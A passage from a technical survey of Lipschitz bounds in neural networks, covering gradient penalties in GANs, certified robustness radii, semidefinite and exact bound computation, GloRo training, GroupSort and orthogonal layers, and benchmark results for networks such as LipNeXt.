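Huang and colleagues tested the two terms on images made by stacking three handwritten digits, which gives 1,000 combinations. When they penalised the slope only at real images, training diverged under both losses, and the slope at generated images exploded. With both terms, training was stable. The generator produced all 1,000 combinations under their preferred loss, which scores each generated image relative to a real one, and 693 under the standard loss.

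In this experiment the slope measurement is always exact and only the choice of inputs changes, which isolates the effect of where the penalty applies. The result supports the objection by Miyato and colleagues to penalties at data points, but it also shows that a penalty doesn't have to cover every possible input, since covering the images on which the two networks train was enough.

The resulting model, R3GAN, reached an FID of 1.96 on CIFAR-10 without normalisation layers, compared with 14.7 for BigGAN. Most of this gap probably comes from the architecture. In a step-by-step comparison on photographs of faces, the new loss lowered the FID only from 12.5 to 11.7, while modernising both networks brought it to 7.0. Huang and colleagues started this comparison from StyleGAN2, which already used a gradient penalty, and did not include spectral normalisation. R3GAN shows that exact penalties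 can support a strong modern GAN, but not that they would beat layer limits in the same architecture.

GAN designers still use spectral normalisation, for example in *Physics-informed, Generative Adversarial Design of Funicular Shells* (2026), which applies a GAN to structural engineering. It can also be combined with a gradient penalty. *A New Formulation of Lipschitz Constrained With Functional Gradient Learning for GANs* (2025) reports that adding a penalty to spectrally normalised models, including BigGAN, made their images more diverse. The paper argues that the penalty must do more than limit the Lipschitz constant, since normalisation already does that. This conclusion is too strong, because limiting the norm of the reshaped kernel still allows the discriminator's slope to be well above 1. Even under a true limit of 1, a penalty can lower the slope at the images where the generator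 needs it to be small.

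## Certified classifiers: training against the bound itself

Dividing a discriminator's layers by underestimated norms can improve a GAN, but the same error would invalidate a robustness certificate. A certificate is a radius around an input within which no change can alter the predicted class. It requires an upper bound on the network's sensitivity, and a looser bound gives a smaller radius.

### From an output gap to a radius

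Let $L$ be an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of a classifier with outputs $f_1, \dots, f_m$, and let $y$ be the class with the highest output at $x$. The prediction cannot change within the radius

$$r(x) = \frac{f_y(x) - \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L} .$$

An input change of length $\delta$ moves the output vector by at most $L\delta$. The gap between the top output and the runner-up closes fastest when the first falls by $L\delta/\sqrt{2}$ and the second rises by as much, so it shrinks by at most $\sqrt{2}L\delta$. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) stresses that the computation takes a single forward pass once $L$ is known.

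The network worked by hand earlier computes $(3\max(x_1,0),\, 2\max(x_2,0))$. At $x = (2, 1)$ its outputs are 6 and 2, so the gap is 4. The certified radius is 0.47 with the product bound of 6, and 0.94 with the true Lipschitz constant of 3. A bound that is loose by a factor of 2 therefore halves the radius. The nearest input at which the two outputs tie is 1.11 away. Even the larger radius falls short of this distance because the formula assumes the outputs can change at the maximum rate in the direction that closes the gap fastest, and this network's outputs change more slowly in that direction.

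Researchers report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$. The usual choice for small images is $\varepsilon = 36/255 \approx 0.14$, measured as a Euclidean distance with pixel values between 0 and 1. A certificate guarantees only that the prediction is stable, so a wrong prediction can also have one.

Measurements at sample points cannot replace the upper bound. At $x = (-0.1, 1)$, the hand-worked network has outputs 0 and 2 and a Jacobian norm of 2. Using that norm as $L$ gives a radius of 0.71, but a change of length 0.64 can make the outputs tie, because it moves the input into the region where the first unit is active and the slope is steeper. The true constant gives a valid radius of 0.47.

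Even the exact Lipschitz constant gives poor certificates for an ordinary network. Brau and colleagues describe a ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 whose output gap falls from 10.2 to zero within about 0.07 of one image, so its Lipschitz constant must be at least 103. For the same image, a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 had a certified radius of 0.24. Certification therefore needs both a reasonably tight bound and a network trained to have large gaps relative to that bound.

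### Semidefinite programming

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, tighten the global bound by using the fact that ReLU's slope lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the input of a two-layer network changes by $\Delta x$. The inputs to the hidden units change by $z = W_1 \Delta x$ and their outputs by some vector $p$. Each $p_i$ lies between 0 and $z_i$, so $p_i(z_i - p_i)$ is never negative. Their method, LipSDP, looks for non-negative weights $\lambda_i$ and the smallest $\rho$ such that

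$$\|W_2\,p\|^2 + 2\sum_i \lambda_i\, p_i (z_i - p_i) \;\le\; \rho\,\|\Delta x\|^2$$

for all vectors $\Delta x$ and $p$. The sum is non-negative for every $p$ that the network can produce, so $\|W_2\,p\|^2$, the squared change in the output, is at most $\rho\|\Delta x\|^2$, and $\sqrt{\rho}$ is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant. The condition says that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalues, which makes the search a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve.

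For the hand-worked network, the best weights are $\lambda_1 = 1$ and $\lambda_2 = 4$, which give a bound of 3, the exact value. A variant with one shared weight per layer takes less computation and gives 3.57, still below the product bound of 6. For the earlier network $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$, LipSDP gives the true constant of 1, while the product bound is 2.

A third variant, which adds a constraint for every pair of units, does not give a valid bound, although Fazlyab and colleagues describe it as the most accurate. The added constraints imply that two units whose inputs change by the same amount also change their outputs by the same amount, which is false when one is active and the other is not. For $g$, these constraints allow a "bound" arbitrarily close to zero, although the slope of $g$ reaches 1.

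The valid variants take a lot of computation. On a nine-core processor, the version with one weight per unit took 5 seconds for a hidden layer of 500 units and 735 seconds for 3,000. To handle 500 layers of 100 units in about 12 minutes, Fazlyab and colleagues had to split the network into five-layer pieces and multiply their bounds, which brings back some of the looseness.

Later work made these programs faster. Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022), in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, split the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones. Ebihara, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs*, bound the constant near one input and add a test that can confirm the bound is exact. Their programs are intractable for networks with hundreds of ReLUs, so the method first builds a smaller network that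 behaves identically near that input. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* still describes semidefinite methods as much less scalable than the product bound.

### Exact constants for small networks

In *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU Networks*, Jordan and Dimakis (2020) compute the constant over a box of inputs. They give every hidden unit a variable that is 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise, and write the forward and backward passes as linear inequalities. An integer programming solver then searches for the input with the largest gradient. If the solver stops early, it still returns a valid upper bound.

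Other methods were compared with the exact constant on two small networks. One has three hidden layers of 20 units and distinguishes handwritten ones from sevens. The other has hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units and was trained on synthetic data with ten inputs. The table shows running times and average errors relative to the exact constant.

| Method | Result | Digits, time | Digits, error | Synthetic, time | Synthetic, error |
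|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest gradient at random points | too low | 0.33 s | −42% | 0.30 s | −33% |
| Integer program | exact | 69 s | 0 | 39 s | 0 |
| Linear relaxation of that program | upper bound | 0.23 s | +39% | 0.03 s | +362% |
| FastLip (interval arithmetic) | upper bound | 0.002 s | +63% | 0.001 s | +388% |
| LipSDP | upper bound | 21 s | +114% | 2.7 s | +39% |
| Product bound | upper bound | under 0.001 s | +213% | under 0.001 s | +997% |

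Misaligned layers cause only part of the product bound's error. Jordan and Dimakis measure changes to the input by the largest change in any single coordinate, so they convert the product bound by multiplying it by the square root of the number of input coordinates. If they converted LipSDP's result the same way, the factor cancels when the two bounds are compared, and LipSDP was tighter by a factor of about 1.5 on the digits and 8 on the synthetic data. The linear relaxation and FastLip gave tighter bounds than LipSDP on the digits, probably because their bounds only have to hold in a small box around an input, whereas LipSDP's has to hold for all inputs.

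The first row shows the danger of sampling. Underestimating the constant by 42% would make every certified radius 1.7 times too large.

Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact Lipschitz constant of a small network during training. Weight decay produced a larger constant than training without a penalty, while adversarial training lowered it most. The estimates moved further from the true constant as training went on.

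*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact spectral-norm constant by dividing the input box into parts. Interval arithmetic gives each part an upper bound that allows for both states of every undecided unit. The algorithm repeatedly takes the part with the highest bound and splits it along the boundary where one undecided unit switches. It stops when the part with the highest bound has no undecided units, because the network is linear on that part and the bound equals its Jacobian norm.

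| Hidden layers | First bound | Exact constant | Time to exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 8.8 | 6.8 | 0.09 s |
| 15, 10 | 13.0 | 9.5 | 0.28 s |
| 20, 15, 10 | 101.9 | 40.1 | 3.4 s |
| 30, 30, 30 | 139.8 | 19.5 | 79 s |

The program took 19 seconds on the largest network to guarantee a value within a factor of 2, and 26 seconds to guarantee one within a factor of 1.5. The number of parts can grow with the number of linear regions, which can be exponential in the number of units.

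Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing the global Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no exact method can avoid such growth in every case unless P equals NP. For two other norms, Jordan and Dimakis relate approximating the constant to approximating the size of the largest set of unconnected points in a graph. David Zuckerman showed in 2007 that no polynomial-time algorithm can usefully approximate that size unless P equals NP, so the same probably holds for the Lipschitz constant.

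Randomised smoothing avoids the problem by certifying a different classifier, which takes a majority vote over the network's predictions on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$, a rescaled version of each class's vote share has Lipschitz constant at most $1/\sigma$, whatever the network's weights. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and vote shares of 90% and 10%, the certified radius is 0.64. But sampling gives only an estimate of the vote shares, so the guarantee holds only with high probability. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) put the number of forward passes required at thousands to tens of thousands per image.

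### Putting the product bound into the loss

The alternative is to keep the cheap bound and train the network so that the bound becomes useful. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson did this in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (2021). Their method, GloRo, adds an extra output to the classifier,

$$f_\bot(x) = \max_{j \ne y} f_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\,L\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $L$ is the product bound, computed by power iteration on each layer. The extra output wins exactly when the certified radius is below $\varepsilon$. Suppose the two highest ordinary outputs are 2.0 and 1.2 and $\varepsilon = 0.5$. If $L = 1$, the extra output is 1.91 and the prediction is certified. If $L = 2$, it is 2.61 and the classifier abstains.

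Training then minimises the ordinary cross-entropy loss over all the outputs, including the new one. It can lower the loss by widening the gap between the top two outputs or by reducing $L$. Leino and colleagues argue that this makes the global bound tight enough, because the loss contains the same quantity that later determines the certificate.

Tightening the bound without changing the function does nothing useful for a penalty, but it increases the certified radius. The rescaling that lowers the hand-worked network's product bound from 6 to 3 also doubles the certified radius at $(2, 1)$ from 0.47 to 0.94.

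There is some evidence that training tightens the bound. Several kinds of layer are constrained only to have a norm of at most 1, so they may shrink some directions strongly. Hu and colleagues report that these layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training for certification, which leaves little room for misalignment.

Errors in the layer norms can now invalidate a certificate, which was not a concern with penalties. If power iteration underestimates each of ten layer norms by 2%, the certified radius comes out 22% too large. Brau and colleagues recount that Tobler, Syeda and Murray found exploitable errors in GloRo's reference code while building a formally verified certifier. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of the MNIST test set at a radius of 1.58, even though adversarial examples existed within that distance. Gram iteration avoids one source of such errors because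 it approaches the norm from above.

### Dropping inactive units

A certificate only has to hold near one input, so the bound can leave out units that stay inactive throughout that neighbourhood. *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), by Yujia Huang and colleagues, uses such a bound in training.

In the hand-worked network, take $x = (-1, 1)$ and a radius of 0.5. The first coordinate stays below $-0.5$, so hidden unit 1 is inactive at every point within the radius. Deleting its row from $W_1$ and its column from $W_2$ leaves layers with norms 1 and 2. Their product, 2, is the exact local constant, while the global product bound is 6.

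The local bound is still a product of norms, so it takes far less computation than semidefinite programming, but it requires finding the inactive units and recomputing the norms for every image. Misalignment among the remaining units also still loosens the bound. At $x = (2, 1)$, both units are active everywhere within a radius of 0.5, and the local bound is 6 again.

### What ReLU loses when every layer has norm 1

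A simpler way to control the product bound is to limit the norm of every layer to at most 1. ReLU networks with this limit cannot represent some functions whose Lipschitz constant is only 1. Huster, Chiang and Chadha give the absolute value as an example in *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples* (2018).

A chain of ReLU layers with norms of at most 1 cannot compute $|x|$, which has slope 1 for positive $x$ and $-1$ for negative $x$. To match these slopes, the network would have to preserve the length of a small change to the input. No layer can lengthen the change, so no step may shorten it. An inactive unit would shorten it by removing any part of the change that the unit carried. Every unit that carries the change must therefore be active for both positive and negative inputs. These units then act linearly, so the network has the same slope on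 both sides of zero and cannot match $|x|$.

The usual construction, $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, has two layers of norm $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling each down to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$, which halves the output gap and therefore the certified radius. The loss grows with depth. If half of the signal's squared length falls on inactive units at each activation, only 1/32 of its length remains after ten activations. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* identifies this shrinking of gradients as the obstacle and replaces ReLU with GroupSort, which divides the units into groups and sorts the values within each group.

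Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never shortens a signal. With groups of two, the absolute value needs one hidden layer:

1. Multiply $x$ by the column $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, which has norm 1. The hidden units hold $x/\sqrt{2}$ and $-x/\sqrt{2}$.
2. Sort them in descending order, which gives $|x|/\sqrt{2}$ and $-|x|/\sqrt{2}$.
3. Multiply by the row $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. The result is $|x|$.

*Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* proves that suitably constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function with a single output. Brau and colleagues caution that the proof measures the size of an input change by its largest coordinate, and that the result does not immediately extend to Euclidean distance.

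ReLU is not useless for this purpose, because a residual connection can restore what it removes. One existing design computes

$$x - \frac{2}{\|\theta\|_2^2}\,\theta^{\top}\mathrm{ReLU}(\theta x + b) ,$$

which has Lipschitz constant at most 1 for any weights $\theta$ and biases $b$. For a single input with $\theta = 1$ and $b = 0$ it gives $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$. The generic rule for residual blocks would give a bound of 3. Brau and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb that residual ReLU networks with Lipschitz constant 1 can approximate every scalar function with that constant on a bounded region.

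### Orthogonal layers

A weight matrix of norm 1 may still shrink most directions, whereas an orthogonal matrix shrinks none. If all the weight matrices are square and orthogonal and the activations sort their inputs, the Jacobian is a product of orthogonal matrices at almost every input, so its norm is exactly 1 and equals the product bound. The bound can be loose for rectangular layers. For example, a column $(1, 0)$ followed by a row $(0, 1)$, with no activation between them, always outputs zero even though both layers have norm 1.

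Brau and colleagues group the methods for obtaining orthogonal weights by where they act. A penalty on $\|W^{\top}W - I\|_F^2$ pulls the matrix towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A parameterisation computes an orthogonal matrix from unrestricted numbers. For example, the matrix exponential of $\theta - \theta^{\top}$ is orthogonal for every square matrix $\theta$, and in two dimensions it is a rotation. Another parameterisation repeats the step

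$$W \leftarrow W\big(I + \tfrac{1}{2}(I - W^{\top}W)\big) ,$$

which takes a singular value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87 and then 0.98. If the starting matrix has norm at most 1, the singular values approach 1 from below, so stopping early loosens the bound but does not invalidate it.

The third group changes the optimiser. LipNeXt multiplies each orthogonal matrix by a small rotation at every update. The rotations are close to the identity, so a few terms of a power series approximate them well. Small errors accumulate, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

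Convolutions are hard to make orthogonal. Hu and colleagues prove that a convolution within a single channel, on an image that wraps around at its edges, preserves all lengths only if its kernel has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or $-1$. Such a kernel only shifts the image, and flips its sign if the entry is $-1$. LipNeXt therefore has no convolutions. It shifts a quarter of its channels by one pixel, a sixteenth in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Instead of sorting, it takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which also preserves lengths.

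### Certified accuracy

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent, as Hu and colleagues list them. LiResNet, the successor of GloRo, trains against the product of its blocks' norms. BRONet uses orthogonal convolutions, and AOL uses layers that are only nearly orthogonal. None of these networks had extra training data.

| Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
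| AOL (2022) | 136 million | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83 million | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 million | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 million | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |

AOL has the highest certified accuracy at the largest radius and the lowest clean accuracy. Part of this trade-off comes from the loss function. Brau and colleagues explain that requiring a larger gap, or softening the loss with a higher temperature, raises certified accuracy at large radii but lowers clean accuracy.

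Images generated by a diffusion model improved all the methods. With them, a 512-million-parameter LipNeXt reached 92.7% clean accuracy and certified accuracies of 81.7%, 68.6% and 55.8% at the three radii. On CIFAR-100, it reached 63.6% clean accuracy and 55.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius.

| Network | Parameters | Clean, 36/255 | Certified, 36/255 | Clean, radius 1 | Certified, radius 1 |
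|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6 | 35.0 | 18.8 | 14.2 |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3 | 37.6 | not listed | not listed |
| BRONet, generated images | 86 million | 52.3 | 40.7 | not listed | not listed |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0 | 41.2 | 41.0 | 22.4 |

At the smaller radius, LipNeXt's certified accuracy is 3.6 points higher than that of BRONet trained without generated images, but only half a point higher than that of BRONet trained with them, although LipNeXt has more than 20 times as many parameters. Part of its advantage is speed. On eight H100 processors, an epoch took 8.9 minutes for a LipNeXt with a billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet. LiResNet took 5.3 minutes but sometimes overflowed in 16-bit arithmetic, so Hu and colleagues trained it in 32-bit. Low precision also puts the guarantee at risk, because the guarantee assumes that the weights are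 orthogonal.

Unlike in ordinary networks, these bounds stayed useful as depth increased. On 400 ImageNet classes, increasing LipNeXt's depth from 8 to 64 layers raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.4% to 26.9%, and accuracy was 26.8% with 128 layers. However, Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Looseness, the constraint and the data

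Ordinary ResNet-18 networks reach about 93% to 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while the larger LipNeXt reaches 73.2% certified accuracy at 36/255 without extra data. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Brau and colleagues measure how much of this gap comes from the looseness of the bound and how much from the constraint on the network, but their results put some limits on each contribution.

The certificate's looseness can directly account for at most 11.8 points of it. The network classifies 85.0% of the images correctly and certifies 73.2%, so its true robust accuracy lies somewhere between. Some of the images without a certificate do have an adversarial example within the radius. Testing the same network with strong attacks would lower the upper end of the range. At 108/255 the range is 41.7 points, which is too wide to be very informative.

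A loose bound can also do harm during training, by making the network flatter than it needs to be. A comparison using generated images suggests that this effect differs little between methods. At 36/255, several kinds of orthogonal layer certified between 76.4% and 78.3%, and "Lip-reg", evidently the product-bound method, certified 78.1%. Training against the product bound therefore did about as well as building a tight bound into the layers, which supports the argument of Leino and colleagues. The comparison would not reveal any looseness that all the methods share.

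Limiting the Lipschitz constant does little to reduce clean accuracy by itself. Dividing a classifier's outputs by its Lipschitz constant reduces the constant to 1 without changing any prediction. *An Adaptive Orthogonal Convolution Scheme for Efficient and Flexible CNN Architectures* (2025) trained a network with Lipschitz constant at most 1 to 91.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at 36/255 was zero. Training for robustness instead gave 64.3% certified accuracy and 74% clean accuracy. Clean accuracy falls because robustness requires large gaps between outputs while the Lipschitz constant is limited.

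Part of that loss in accuracy comes from a shortage of data. Adding generated images to the training data of the 256-million-parameter LipNeXt raised its certified accuracy by 6.0 points at 36/255, 9.2 at 72/255 and 11.6 at 108/255, with the architecture and certification method unchanged. Brau and colleagues cite Prach and Lampert's measurement that doubling the training set adds about 5% to certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. At the larger radii, more data helped far more than the choice among orthogonal layers and the product bound, which changed certified accuracy by at most about two points.
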